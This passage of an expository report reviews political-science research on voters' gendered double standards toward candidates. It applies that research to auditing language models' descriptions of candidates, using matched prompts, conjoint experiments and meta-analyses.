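# Gendered double standards in language models' descriptions of political candidates

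## What counts as a gendered double standard in a description of a candidate

A gendered double standard is a rule of judgement that changes with a person's gender, so that the same act earns a man credit and a woman blame, or the reverse. Political scientists have spent decades looking for such standards among voters. The question now also applies to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, because some voters ask chatbots who a candidate is, what the candidate has done and who won a debate. The answers may contain a double standard that hurts women, one that hurts men, or none at all.

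In an invented example, a state senator has served two terms, chaired the transport committee and passed a road-funding bill after publicly turning down three compromise offers. A voter pastes this record into a chatbot under the name Ellen Marsh and asks for a short summary. The summary describes a senator who "can be difficult to work with". Another voter enters the same prompt, word for word, but with the name Alan Marsh, and the summary describes a senator who "held out for a better deal". The name is the gender cue, the part of a prompt that indicates the candidate's gender. Two prompts that differ only in that cue are matched prompts.

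One pair of summaries is weak evidence that the model is biased. Language models pick their words partly at random, so on a second try Alan might be the one described as difficult. Metaxa and Engler (2026), in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, estimate from preliminary work that researchers need to repeat the same prompt 15 to 25 times to get a reliable result. Even a difference that persists across repetitions has more than one possible explanation. The model may write less warmly about women whatever they have done, or it may describe the refusals more harshly when they are Ellen's. To distinguish between these, a researcher also needs summaries of the same record with the refusals taken out.

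### Level gaps, stereotyped descriptions and double standards

People use the word "bias" for at least three different things here, and a model can have any one of them without the others.

A level gap is the average difference in outcome between the woman and man versions of otherwise identical material. For example, if readers rate how favourable each summary is, and the women's versions score 4 points lower on average than the men's, the level gap is 4 points.

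A stereotyped description gives a candidate traits, roles or issues associated with their gender without support in the source material. Suppose the summary calls Ellen Marsh "a compassionate voice for families" when her record is entirely about roads. The phrase is a compliment and may well raise her rating, so a model can stereotype candidates and still show no level gap, or even a gap in women's favour. To find the stereotype, someone has to check the summary against the record. If the record included a childcare bill, the same phrase might be fair.

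Selective emphasis is hard to classify under this scheme. Suppose the record mentions two children, and the model includes them in Ellen's summary but leaves them out of Alan's. The source supports everything in Ellen's summary, so the description isn't stereotyped in the strict sense. The omission creates a double standard only if the children change how the two candidates come across, but the difference is worth recording either way.

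A double standard exists when the same attribute or behaviour changes the evaluation of a woman and of a man by different amounts. Four scores are enough to show one. Suppose readers score many summaries of the Marsh record from 0 to 100 for how favourable they are, and the averages come out as follows (the numbers are made up):

| | Record without the refusals | Record with the refusals | Change |
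|---|---|---|---|
| Ellen Marsh | 62 | 54 | −8 |
| Alan Marsh | 60 | 63 | +3 |

Assertiveness costs the woman 8 points and earns the man 3, so the two standards differ by 11 points.

The level gap in the same table is much smaller, at 3.5 points, with Ellen's scores averaging 58 and Alan's 61.5. If both of Alan's scores were 3 points lower, at 57 and 60, the averages would be 58 and 58.5. An auditor who looked only at averages would then clear the model, even though assertiveness would still lower Ellen's score by 8 points and raise Alan's by 3.

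It works in the other direction too. Leave Alan at 60 and 63, and give Ellen 54 and 57. She now trails by 6 points with either record, which is a bigger gap than before and one she could fairly complain about. But the refusals add 3 points for each of them, so these numbers contain no double standard about assertiveness. (There could be one about some other trait that the auditor never varied.)

Another weakness of averages is that they depend on which records an auditor chooses. In the original table, Ellen is 2 points ahead on the quiet record and 9 points behind on the combative one. An auditor who tested only quiet records would correctly report a slight advantage for women, while one who tested the same model only on combative records would correctly report a heavy penalty.

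We can't tell from the 11 points alone whether the model is too hard on Ellen or too easy on Alan. That would take a baseline from outside the table.

A double standard can also be a difference in how much evidence a model requires before it applies a description. For example, a model might call Alan "experienced" after one term in office but Ellen only after two. An auditor who tested only newcomers and veterans would miss this, because the descriptions differ only when both candidates have served exactly one term.

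### How training could produce an asymmetry

A language model writes text one small piece at a time, picking each piece according to how likely it is to follow the text before it. Developers first train the model on a very large body of text. The model predicts the next piece, and the training software adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right piece more likely. This repeats a vast number of times. Developers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further to change how it answers. They show it examples of good answers, or have people or other models compare two answers and pick the better one, and then train the model to give answers more like the preferred ones.

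Either stage of training could introduce a double standard. If reporters have tended to call stubborn women "difficult" and stubborn men "principled", a model that learns to predict their sentences learns the same habit. Fine-tuning could preserve the habit if raters find the harsh line about Ellen natural and accept it. It could also overcorrect if raters looking for sexism mark down criticism of women but accept the same criticism of men, which would teach the model to go easier on women.

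Metaxa and Engler review research in which training data, later training and system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) all changed how models answer political questions. Because that research concerns political viewpoints, it makes a gender asymmetry from the same sources plausible but doesn't show that one exists. Finding out whether a given model has one requires measuring it.

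### Summaries, biographies and debate assessments

Descriptions of candidates reach voters in several forms, and three of them matter most for this question.

The simplest kind of description is a summary of supplied material, as in the Marsh case. The user provides a voting record, a platform or a news article, and the model condenses it. Anyone can then check each claim against the source. This seems to be a common use. *Voters are using AI to fact-check*, an Anchor Change newsletter article, reports on a poll by the Rainey Center, a US policy organisation. Among voters who had used AI for political information or might do so, the top use was summarising news or political topics, at 44%.

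For a biography, the user gives a name or a list of names, and the model writes from its training or a web search rather than from a fixed source. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *‘Who should I vote for?’* (2026) describes a Baltimore voter who photographed his ballot before the Maryland primary, asked Claude for bullet points on each candidate, checked some of the links and filled in the ballot on the spot. This took him an hour, compared with about 20 hours for the previous election.

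Biographies of real people are much harder to compare than summaries, because the material on two candidates is never equal. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes a West Virginia voter's long ChatGPT session about the Senate race. On immigration, ChatGPT listed several of Senator Shelley Moore Capito's positions. It reported finding less detailed material on Rachel Fetty Anderson, and so it had avoided "assigning her generic Democratic positions without evidence". Both candidates are women, so gender can't explain the difference in detail, but many readers would have suspected that it did if Capito had been a man. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, says in the Inquirer article that current tools probably favour candidates who are more vocal in the local press and on social media, since their views are easier to find.

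The third form is the assessment of a debate, where the user supplies a transcript or recording, or just names the event, and asks who did better. The model has to judge conduct such as interrupting, attacking or dodging a question, so a double standard has more opportunities to appear. Evidence that voters ask for this is thin and mostly anecdotal. The nearest case in the Inquirer article is that of David Rand, a Cornell University professor who studies AI persuasion. Before a school board election, he uploaded an hour-long video of a candidate forum and asked which candidates best matched his values, rather than who did better.

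This report studies descriptions rather than recommendations mainly because chatbots rarely give recommendations. In the last days before the November 2026 midterms, researchers at Princeton had 160 ChatGPT users in five states put election questions through their own accounts. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports that the two models used to score the answers labelled 2 of 576 replies to requests for voting advice as containing an outright endorsement. Answers leaned slightly towards the user's own party when ChatGPT could draw on its memory of earlier chats, and the lean seemed to come from what the answers emphasised. The study measured partisan slant, not gender, but if a gender asymmetry reaches voters, it is likely to do so through emphasis and choice of words.

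### How many voters use chatbots to learn about candidates

Estimates for the United States in 2026 run from under a tenth of the public to about two fifths, and most of that spread probably comes from what pollsters asked:

- From 12 to 18 October, Pew Research Center surveyed 5,273 adults. Van Green (2026), in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, reports that 8% said they were using chatbots "for information related to the 2026 elections".
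- In the Rainey Center's poll, from the spring, 9% of voters said they had at some point used AI tools to learn about politics or to reach a decision as a voter.
- From 5 to 10 May, the polling firm Change Research asked 1,892 registered voters how likely they were to turn to each of several sources to learn about the 2026 candidates. Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) puts the share who were very or somewhat likely to use a chatbot at 15%, with 58% very unlikely.
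- From 6 to 16 March, the survey firm Verasight asked 1,000 adults to give their reasons for using AI chatbots to inform themselves about politics. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), 56% picked the option "I never use chatbots to inform myself about politics", which leaves about 44% who do so at least sometimes.
- In a February poll that Metaxa and Engler cite, 39% of voters were very or somewhat likely to use AI chatbots to learn about candidates or elections.

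The drop from 39% in February to 15% in May is not evidence of a trend, because the figures come from separate polls with different wording. Intentions are an unreliable guide anyway. In November 2023, AP-NORC's *There Is Bipartisan Concern About the Use of AI* already reported that 14% of adults were at least somewhat likely to use AI for information about the coming presidential election.

Pew's 8% is the best figure for actual use, because Pew asked a large random-sample panel about their current behavior a few weeks before the vote. It covers all election information, including where to vote. *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), a report on the news site Fingerlakes1, gives figures for the 427 respondents who used chatbots this way. Of these, 76% looked for candidates' positions, 65% for information about candidates' lives and careers, and 40%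 for suggestions on how to choose. This means roughly 5% of American adults were asking chatbots for what amounts to a candidate biography. The percentages for this small group have a margin of error of 5.7 points.

These users also trust AI more than the general public does. In AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), a July and August survey of 1,036 adults, only 9% were extremely or very confident that information from AI is reliable and factual. In the Rainey Center poll, 59% of voters who already used AI for political information said they trusted what they got.

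Many more people see AI-written text about candidates without opening a chatbot, because Google now places AI summaries above its search results. In the Change Research poll, 62% of voters planned to use Google Search to learn about candidates, four times the share for chatbots. The Algorithms+Elections Project cites an earlier Pew finding that 65% of Americans come across AI summaries in search results at least sometimes. A voter who searches for a candidate's name may therefore get a short biography without asking for one, though Caucus AI notes that it is unclear what share of political searches produce a summary.

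## What vote-choice experiments show about voters and women candidates

Political scientists have been running experiments since the 1970s to test whether voters prefer male candidates. For recent voters, they mostly find no such preference on average. These findings are relevant to language models because a chatbot trained on human writing might share voters' prejudices.

### The same speech from a man or a woman

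In 1981 the political scientist Virginia Sapiro published *If U.S. Senator Baker Were a Woman*, an experiment that later researchers copied and modified several times. Students read a candidate's speech and then filled in a questionnaire about the candidate. Everyone read the same speech, but half believed a man had given it and half believed a woman had. The two versions of the Marsh prompt follow the same design, with a language model in place of the students.

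King and Matland (1999), in *Partisanship and the Impact of Candidate Gender in Congressional Elections*, reviewed Sapiro's experiment and 13 others from the same quarter-century. Sapiro's readers thought the woman would be better on education and health, and the man better on farm and military issues. They also rated the woman higher on honesty and integrity. The speech was identical for both candidates, so these differences must have come from the readers.

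Respondents voted in nine of the experiments, and in eight of them, including Sapiro's, the candidate's gender had no direct effect on the vote. In the exception, from 1975, being a woman hurt candidates for president and helped candidates for city council. Sapiro's students stereotyped the candidate, but there was no level gap in their votes.

King and Matland criticized this literature because 13 of the 14 experiments used students and 13 left out the candidate's party, which is the best predictor of how people vote. For their own experiment, in December 1993, pollsters read a short description of a Republican businessperson running for Congress to a random sample of 820 adults. Half heard the candidate described as a man and half as a woman. Democrats and independents were more willing to trust and vote for the woman than the man, but among Republicans, being a woman brought associations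 that could hurt her.

Another weakness of a short speech or description is that it leaves a lot out. A reader may assume that a woman has less experience or more liberal views than a man, and vote on that assumption. An experiment that varies only the name can't distinguish this reader from one who dislikes the idea of women in office.

### How a conjoint experiment works

A conjoint experiment gets around much of this problem by stating the things that voters would otherwise guess. Market researchers developed the method to find out which features sell a product. Ono and Burden (2018), in *The Contingent Effects of Candidate Sex on Voter Choice*, used it on 1,583 American adults in March 2016, and their experiment is a good one to follow step by step:

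1. They drew up a list of 13 attributes: sex, age, race, family, years in office, a salient personal trait, party, area of expertise, favourability in the polls, and positions on four issues. Each attribute had between two and six possible values.
2. For each candidate, a computer picked a value for every attribute at random. One pair consisted of a divorced Hispanic Republican woman of 52 with 12 years in office, and a married Asian American Democratic woman of 60 with four years.
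3. The respondent saw the two candidates side by side in a table and chose one.
4. Each respondent did this ten times with fresh pairs, five times for president and five times for the House of Representatives. That made 15,830 choices in all.
5. Ono and Burden then compared how often people chose the women and how often they chose the men. The difference is the average marginal component effect (AMCE) of gender, meaning the average change in the chance of being chosen when gender changes, across all the combinations of other attributes.

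The random draw in step 2 isolates the effect of gender. In real American elections, women candidates are more often Democrats and tend to run in seats that are harder to win, so a raw comparison of vote shares mixes the effect of gender with those of party and district. In the experiment, the women and men have the same mix of parties, ages and careers, apart from chance differences, so those traits can't explain a gap in their support. The table also tells respondents each candidate's party and experience, which leaves them less to guess. Ono and Burden concede that the table may not rule out every stereotype.

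The 13 attributes allow 9,953,280 different candidates, but the respondents saw only 31,660 profiles. The researchers can still estimate the AMCE, because it requires comparing the average for all the women with the average for all the men, not one complete profile with another.

AMCEs look smaller than the gap in an actual contest between a man and a woman because about half of the random pairs contain two women or two men. Neither gender can win more often in those pairs, so including them roughly halves the estimate. Ono and Burden estimated a penalty for women of 1.3 points across all pairs and 2.5 points in pairs with one man and one woman. A gap of 2.5 points means that the woman wins 48.75% of such pairs and the man 51.25%.

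### The pooled result of 67 experiments

Any one experiment covers one set of respondents and one list of attributes. Schwarz and Coppock (2022), in *What Have We Learned about Gender from Candidate Choice Experiments?*, tried to collect every such experiment, published or not. They included conjoint experiments and vignette experiments, in which people read a description of a candidate with one or a few details varied at random. A study qualified if the researchers had randomised the candidate's gender and the outcome was a vote or could be converted into one, which excluded studies that measured only favourability or perceived competence. They found 67 experiments in 49 papers through citations, web searches and word of mouth, with about 120,000 respondents on six continents.

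Most of the 67 experiments were designed to study something other than gender, such as candidates' social class or their dissent from the party line, and included gender as one of several candidate attributes. That is probably an advantage, because few of the researchers had a reason to leave a paper unpublished over its results for gender.

Schwarz and Coppock obtained the raw data for 48 experiments and recalculated the effect of gender in each as the difference in average support between women and men candidates. For the other 19, they took the figures from the published text or measured them off the graphs. They then averaged all 67 with a random-effects model, which allows the true effect to differ from place to place and estimates the mean of those effects.

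On average, being a woman raised a candidate's support by 1.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.1 to 2.5. Women did better in 47 of the experiments and worse in 18. The estimate stayed at 1.8 when the highest and lowest results were dropped. The breakdown looks like this:

| Group | Effect of being a woman, in points | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All experiments | +1.8 | 67 |
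| Democratic respondents (US) | +4.2 | 20 |
| Independent respondents (US) | +3.3 | 20 |
| Republican respondents (US) | −1.4 | 20 |
| Women respondents | +3.0 | 36 |
| Men respondents | +0.9 | 36 |
| White candidates (US) | +2.2 | 16 |
| Black candidates (US) | +0.9 | 16 |
| Experiments after 2014 | +2.1 | 63 |
| Experiments up to 1998 | −4.7 | 4 |

The largest well-supported difference is by respondents' party, with Republicans differing significantly from both other groups. Republicans may like women candidates less, or they may assume that a woman is more liberal than a man with the same profile and vote accordingly. Schwarz and Coppock say that their data can't distinguish between these explanations. Women and men respondents also differ significantly, though both groups lean towards women candidates. The difference between white and Black candidates is not significant.

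The estimate from the four old experiments is too imprecise for the last two rows to show progress. Their average could plausibly lie anywhere from −11.8 to +2.5. Fox and Smith's *The Role Of Candidate Sex In Voter Decision-Making* (1998), one of the four, reported bias against women among college students in Wyoming and California and warned against generalising from a single region.

The same warning applies to the pooled average. The estimates for Afghanistan, Jordan, Tunisia and Vietnam were negative. Of three experiments in Japan, one found an advantage for women, one found an advantage for men and one found an effect of exactly zero. More than half of the 67 experiments took place in the United States, so the average reflects American voters more than any others.

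All of these figures are level gaps. Teele, Kalla and Rosenbluth looked for double standards in a conjoint experiment of 2018.

### President and Congress

Ono and Burden's experiment, one of the 67, found a 1.3-point penalty for women, contrary to the average result. The penalty came entirely from presidential contests, in which respondents were 2.4 points less likely to choose a woman (p = 0.003, meaning that if gender made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large about three times in a thousand). The gap was close to zero in House contests, though the difference between the two offices was only just significant (p = 0.046).

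A penalty of 2.4 points is about half the 4.7-point advantage that candidates with four years of experience in office had over those with none. After adjusting for same-sex pairs, which dilute the measured effect, this penalty would leave a woman with roughly 47.6% of the vote against a man in a presidential race, which is enough to lose a close race.

Ono and Burden suggest that respondents showed more bias against women in presidential contests than in congressional ones because a woman president is unfamiliar. Americans have seen many women in Congress but have had to imagine one as president. The usual explanation is that people want a strong leader as president and think of men as stronger leaders. This can't fully explain the difference here, because the computer assigned "provides strong leadership" to women as often as to men. Hillary Clinton was running for the Democratic nomination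 at the time, but respondents who didn't dislike her also tended to show more bias in the presidential contests.

Ono and Burden (2017), in the conference version of the same paper, also break the penalty down by voter. It appeared among male voters but not female voters, though the difference between the two groups was not significant. Independents penalised women by 3.2 points, Republicans by about 2 and Democrats not at all. Republicans' penalty rose to 2.8 points when both candidates came from the same party, as in a primary, and vanished when the parties differed. They suggest that partisans who can tell from a party label how a candidate will vote in office have less reason to care who the candidate is. The result for independents is weak support for this theory, because independents favoured women by 3.3 points in Schwarz and Coppock's 20 American experiments.

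As with the Marsh scores, the finding of no gap for Congress could reflect opposing effects that cancel out. An AMCE is an average, so it can be near zero if, for example, being a woman helped Democratic candidates and hurt Republican ones.

Ham, Imai and Janson (2022) built a test for this situation in *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis* and ran it on Ono and Burden's congressional data. They trained a model to predict respondents' choices from the candidate profiles, including combinations of attributes, and from the respondents' own characteristics. They calculated a single number for how much the model relied on gender, alone or in combination. To see how large that number would be by chance, they reassigned the candidates' genders by coin flip, left everything else unchanged, and repeated the calculation many times. Very few of the datasets with reassigned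 genders gave a number as large as the real one (p just under 0.03). The ordinary AMCE test on the same data gave a p-value of about 0.9.

Gender probably did affect vote choice for Congress. The largest combinations in the model involved gender, the candidate's party, and either the respondent's party or their interest in politics. This has the form of a double standard, since for some voters the party label changes a woman's chances and a man's by different amounts. The p-value doesn't show how big the effect is or whom it helps. This is also a single result at a moderate level of significance, and a simpler test with only the gender-and-party combination gave p = 0.15.

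### Objections to the experiments

Respondents may hide their prejudice, because most people know they aren't supposed to mind a woman candidate and can easily give the acceptable answer in a survey. There is some reason to worry about this. Ono and Burden note that about 20% of Americans openly say that men make better political leaders, and that studies using techniques designed to draw out honest answers have found a group hostile to a woman president.

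The standard reply is that a conjoint table lets people reject a woman without appearing biased, because they can point to her age or her position on the deficit. With 13 attributes on the screen, it is also hard to tell what the researchers are studying. Schwarz and Coppock add that people seem to do little to please researchers in online surveys. In one experiment they cite, telling participants more about the purpose of the study didn't change their answers. In another, changing what participants knew about the researcher didn't change their answers either, even to questions about gender roles and women presidents.

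This reply is fairly convincing against a large hidden bias. The same method detected a penalty for women running for president, so respondents don't conceal everything. The reply is less convincing against a small bias, because the average advantage for women is under 2 points and a little concealment could produce that.

The profiles are also artificial. A random draw sometimes produces a candidate whom voters would rarely meet, such as a Republican who supports abortion rights and wants to raise taxes. Ono and Burden removed the implausible combinations and got almost the same results. They also cite a study of Swiss referendums in which conjoint answers closely matched real votes.

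*Selecting for Masculinity*, an article about women in the Republican Party, objects that experiments compare men and women with identical profiles, while the typical men and women in real elections may present themselves quite differently. If a party's selectors favour women who come across as masculine, an experiment with identical profiles won't detect it. Dropping a few profiles would not easily solve this problem. The objection is sound, but identical profiles are still the right comparison for finding out whether gender alone changes a judgement.

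Abramson, Koçak and Magazinnik proved that a positive average marginal component effect (AMCE) for women doesn't imply that most people prefer women, because a minority with strong preferences can outweigh a majority with weak ones. Suppose that 40 voters in 100 choose the woman in 60% of mixed pairs, and the other 60 choose her in 48%. Women then win 52.8% of the choices overall, although most voters lean towards men. Schwarz and Coppock accept this, and present their 1.8 points as an average effect on support, making no claim about what the majority wants.

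The last objection to these experiments is that people may behave differently in a real election. In *Voter Sexism and Electoral Penalties for Women Candidates*, Shorrocks, Ralph-Morrow and de Geus (2025) matched about 26,000 survey respondents to the 5,346 candidates who ran in their districts in national elections in Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States in 2019 and 2020. They looked only at districts where voters could choose between a man and a woman. After adjusting for party, incumbency and the party's previous result in the district, they found that women had no advantage or disadvantage in Australia, Britain or Canada, and a small advantage in the United States.

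Without the adjustment, women in Canada and the United States appeared to do worse than men, mainly because they ran in harder districts. Canadian women ran in districts where their party had trailed the winner by 42 points on average, compared with 34 for men.

Shorrocks and colleagues also point out that nearly all of the experiments force people to choose a candidate. They found only six among Schwarz and Coppock's 67 that let respondents pick nobody. In the American data, where official records show who voted, party supporters with sexist attitudes were about 20 percentage points more likely to stay at home than non-sexist supporters when their party's candidate was a woman. When the candidate was a man, sexism made no difference to turnout. A forced-choice experiment would miss this effect because respondents can't abstain.

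The women who run for office may be better candidates than the men. If so, equal results in real elections would mean that voters are penalizing women. Shorrocks and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Fulton and Dhima, which found that Democratic women were less likely to win than Democratic men once qualifications were held constant. Experiments avoid this problem by making the candidates equal, but the votes are hypothetical. Although the two methods have different weaknesses, neither finds a large general penalty for women in recent legislative elections in these countries.

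### What an auditor should expect

The average respondent in recent American experiments favors women by a point or two, so a language model that did the same would resemble that respondent more closely than one that preferred men across the board. If an auditor finds such an advantage for women, it isn't by itself evidence that developers overcorrected during fine-tuning.

Voters' responses to women candidates also depend on the contest and the audience, so it makes sense for an audit of language models to vary both. An audit that used only candidates for Congress could miss a penalty for women running for president.

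Votes are only a rough guide to how models describe candidates, though. Models learn from the writing of journalists and commentators, who may be harsher or kinder to women than voters are. Sapiro's readers also formed different impressions of the same candidate without changing their votes, and a model could do the same.

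## Where voters judge women and men by different standards

Voters can like women candidates about as much as men on average and still hold them to a different standard. *A High Bar or a Double Standard?*, an article about two simulated presidential campaigns, gives a clear example. In the second campaign, in December 2013, 377 Americans recruited online spent about ten minutes reading about two invented candidates, choosing what to read from headlines that scrolled down the screen. Their own party's candidate was a woman for some participants and a man for others. Six of the items, such as an account of a debate and a newspaper editorial, made this candidate look either competent or incompetent.

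At the end, participants rated both candidates from 0 to 100. The table shows how many points ahead they put their own party's candidate, on average:

| | Competent portrayal | Incompetent portrayal | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 16.6 | −7.0 | −23.6 |
| Man | 7.0 | 4.4 | −2.6 |

Averaged across the two portrayals, the woman's and the man's scores are less than a point apart. But looking incompetent lowered the woman's score by 23.6 points and the man's by only 2.6. The votes followed the same pattern.

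The earlier campaign, with 449 participants in 2012, produced a smaller double standard. Portraying the candidate as incompetent lowered the woman's rating by 10.4 points and the man's by 2.4. This time participants also rated women about 10 points lower overall, and the double standard didn't show up reliably in their votes. Democrats outnumbered Republicans by about three to one in both campaigns, so neither sample resembles the American electorate.

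The article's explanation is that bad news activates a latent stereotype of women as less competent leaders. Readers take a woman's poor debate performance as confirmation of what they half expected, but give a man the benefit of the doubt. Good press about a woman does not activate the stereotype, so an experiment with only well-qualified candidates would miss its effect.

### Traits and issues

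Competence is one of several stereotyped traits, which researchers usually sort into agentic traits, such as being decisive, competitive and tough, and communal traits, such as being warm, caring and cooperative. Dolan and Lynch's *Impact of Gender Stereotypes on Voting for Women Candidates* summarises decades of work in which people saw women candidates as more compassionate, honest and consensus-oriented, and men as stronger leaders who would do better in a crisis. Much like Sapiro's students, people tend to trust women more on care issues such as health and welfare, and men more on defence and the economy.

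Much of this literature goes back to two 1993 papers by Leonie Huddy and Nayda Terkildsen. One is a standard citation for the lists of traits and issues above. In the other, *The Consequences of Gender Stereotypes for Women Candidates at Different Levels*, they concluded that the stereotypes could hurt women, especially in races for national office. That fits with the penalty Ono and Burden found for women running for president but not for the House.

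*Studying Gender Stereotypes of Political Candidates Over Four Decades* (Banducci, Everitt and Gidengil, 2025) pooled 63 studies and found a slight but consistent tendency to credit women candidates with feminine traits and skills and men with masculine ones. It found no consistent decline over time. Laboratory experiments were more likely than other designs to show stereotyping, so the artificial setting may account for some of the effect.

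These findings concern stereotyped descriptions and don't imply that anyone loses votes. *Fit for Office?*, a study of Dutch voters, found that gender stereotypes did not explain how voters evaluated candidates. The Netherlands has strong parties, so individual candidates may matter less there than in the United States.

### Qualifications and shifting standards

In *Shifting standards*, Bauer (2020) tested whether women need better qualifications than men to get the same credit. Across several survey experiments, voters held women to higher standards than men, which reduced women's support. The chapter *Do Voters Expect Women to Be Better than Men?*, in a book published the same year, sets out the theory that voters judge a candidate's qualifications against what they think is typical, and that this comparison depends on the candidate's gender.

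Bauer took this idea from the shifting-standards model, which the social psychologist Monica Biernat developed with colleagues. According to the model, people judge members of a group against what they expect of that group. For example, most people would call a woman of 5 feet 10 inches "very tall" and a man of the same height "fairly average". They know the two are equally tall, but the words mean different things for women and men.

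Judging women and men by different standards can also hide a low opinion of women. Suppose that readers of the Marsh record expect less of women legislators. They rate both Ellen and Alan "very effective", but they mean that Ellen is very effective for a woman. When asked to guess how many bills each senator will pass next term, they say four for Ellen and six for Alan. The difference shows up here because a number of bills means the same thing for both senators. Other measures of this kind include rankings, sums of money and years of experience.

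At first, the model seems to conflict with Bauer's result. If people expect less of women, a well-qualified woman should impress them more than an equally qualified man. The 2013 campaign simulation provides slight evidence of this. The competent woman led her opponent by 16.6 points and the competent man led his by 7.0, but the difference was not statistically significant. Voters might also be impressed because, as the Dutch study suggests, they assume that a woman must be exceptionally good to have got so far in politics.

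Low expectations of women are compatible with a high bar, though, because a voter can think a woman has done remarkably well and still want more proof before giving her the job. *A High Bar or a Double Standard?* describes an experiment by Ditonto, Hamilton and Redlawsk that found something like this demand for proof. Participants in a simulated campaign looked up more information about competence and experience when the candidate was a woman. This measure is a count of the items people opened, so shifting standards can't hide the difference.

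Chatbots describe candidates largely in subjective words. If a model calls both a female senator and a male senator "highly effective", it may be applying one standard or two, and readers can't tell which from the phrase alone.

### Ambition, leadership and backlash

Backlash is a penalty for behaviour that violates expectations of one's gender, such as open ambition in a woman. The standard explanation is role congruity theory, from the psychologists Alice Eagly and Steven Karau. People expect leaders to be agentic (assertive and ambitious) and women to be communal (warm and caring), so a woman running for office can seem unfeminine if she acts like a leader and weak if she doesn't.

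Good evidence shows that people picture leaders as masculine. *Are leader stereotypes masculine?* (2011) pooled 40 studies that compared people's descriptions of leaders with their descriptions of men and of women. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, the match was 0.62 for men and 0.25 for women. The masculine image of leaders had weakened over time. The evidence is much less clear on whether voters punish women for departing from feminine stereotypes.

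*The Price of Power* (Brescoll and Okimoto, 2010) reports the best-known experimental evidence that voters judge women and men by different standards. Participants read a politician's website biography, which was the same for a woman and a man. Some versions added sentences that called the politician ambitious and mentioned a "will to power". These sentences made participants less willing to vote for the woman and more willing to vote for the man. Participants reacted against the power-seeking woman partly because she seemed to lack communal qualities, which led them to see her as less competent and to feel moral outrage.

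Saha and Weeks (2020), in *Ambitious Women*, point out that the experiment had only 230 participants, most of them women, and that neither the woman's loss nor the man's gain was more than marginally significant on its own. They also cite an experiment in which 185 Australian students found assertive women leaders more likeable than tentative ones.

Saha and Weeks ran five conjoint experiments between 2017 and 2020, four in the United States and one in Britain, with 3,985 respondents. The Americans chose between two candidates in a primary for governor, and the British between two would-be members of parliament. A table listed each candidate's gender, main talent, plans for policy change, interest in higher office and other details. To check that these details conveyed ambition, the researchers asked respondents to rate how ambitious some of the candidates seemed. Describing a candidate as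 "determined to succeed" rather than "empathetic" raised the rating by 1.1 points on an 11-point scale, and an interest in running for president raised it by 0.6.

The kinds of ambition tested did not hurt women candidates more than men. In a nationally representative sample of 1,249 Americans, women had an overall advantage of 2 points, which did not shrink as the candidates became more ambitious. The other four experiments had consistent results.

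The results by party were less reassuring. In the same sample, Democrats chose women with presidential ambitions 55% of the time, and Republicans 48%. The gap was 14 points in one of the other American experiments and 8 in another. Republicans were about 5 points more supportive of ambitious men than Democrats were, though this difference was only marginally significant. Democrats were also 5 points more favourable to women in general, which accounts for some of the gap over ambitious women. That gap disappeared in the one experiment that told respondents the candidates' party. In Britain, Conservatives were the most favourable to women seeking higher office, though not by a significant margin.

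In *Penalties for going against type*, McDonald and Piatak (2022) found a clearer double standard by having candidates give their own reasons for running. They showed 807 American adults a news item in which Debbie Allen or David Allen announced a run for Congress. One version had only background information. In the others, the candidate claimed to be running "because I know how to lead" or out of care for the people of the district. The leadership claim lowered Debbie's favourability by nearly 8 points and had little effect on David's. The claim about caring raised David's by more than 9 points and had little effect on Debbie's. Male and female respondents reacted in much the same way.

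The result is striking because the sentences are so ordinary, but it depends on one pair of them about one invented candidate. McDonald and Piatak acknowledge that respondents may have read something other than leadership or compassion into the sentences. For example, "I know how to lead" could sound arrogant, in which case the penalty would be for arrogance.

*Do voters punish ambitious women?* tracked voters' reactions to the candidates in the 2020 Democratic presidential primary for 18 months. The women initially got lower ratings for warmth and likability than the men, and participants were less willing to support them. These gaps are hard to attribute to gender alone because the women and men also differed in experience, fame and ideology. And since all of them were running for president, comparing the women with the men can't show how ambition itself affected voters' reactions.

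These studies may conflict because they describe ambition in different words. "Has shown interest in running for president" is a fact in a table, while "will to power" is an accusation. On a University of Bath blog, Saha and Weeks similarly suggested that discrimination might be more likely when the public sees a woman as power-hungry over weeks or months. They also noted that their experiments left out race, so voters may be more accepting of ambitious white women than of others.

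Studies of race and backlash contradict each other. *Can Agentic Black Women Get Ahead?* notes that a 2012 experiment found a penalty for dominant behaviour among white women leaders but not Black ones. Later research found the heaviest backlash against dominant Black women in politics, and other work found that race made no difference to backlash against anger. Results from studies that use white-sounding names may therefore not hold for women who aren't white.

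### How news coverage affects women and men

A chatbot's answer about a candidate resembles a short news item more than the attribute table in a conjoint experiment, so the most relevant human evidence is a meta-analysis of media experiments. *Gender differences and similarities in news media effects on political candidate evaluations*, by Rohrbach, Aaldering and Van der Pas, combined 50 experiments with more than 23,000 participants. The participants came from North America, Europe and South Korea, according to the researchers' summary in The Conversation, *How media attention harms female political candidates*. In each experiment, people read or saw coverage of a woman or a man, and the experimenters varied a choice journalists normally make, such as whether to mention the candidate's children.

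Rohrbach and colleagues took 671 comparisons between women and men from these experiments and sorted them by type of coverage and type of judgement. For each combination they calculated two numbers:

- The effect size, Hedges' g, is the gap between women's and men's ratings in standard deviations, a measure of how widely ratings vary. Negative values mean that women did worse. A gap of 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.8 is large.
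- The Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. A factor of 8 for a gender difference means that the data fit a difference eight times better than no difference. A factor of 2 settles very little.

Each effect size measures the gap between how voters evaluate women and men under one kind of coverage. It indicates a double standard only if the gap would differ under other coverage. That is a reasonable inference for large gaps, because Schwarz and Coppock found only a small average advantage for women across experiments. It is less certain for gaps close to zero.

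Voters responded similarly to women and men for most kinds of coverage, most clearly for coverage of policy issues. For stereotypically masculine issues such as defence, the data favoured no gender difference in voting over a difference by a factor of 11. The evidence for feminine issues pointed the same way but was less decisive. Candidates of either gender apparently risk little by campaigning on issues stereotypically associated with the other.

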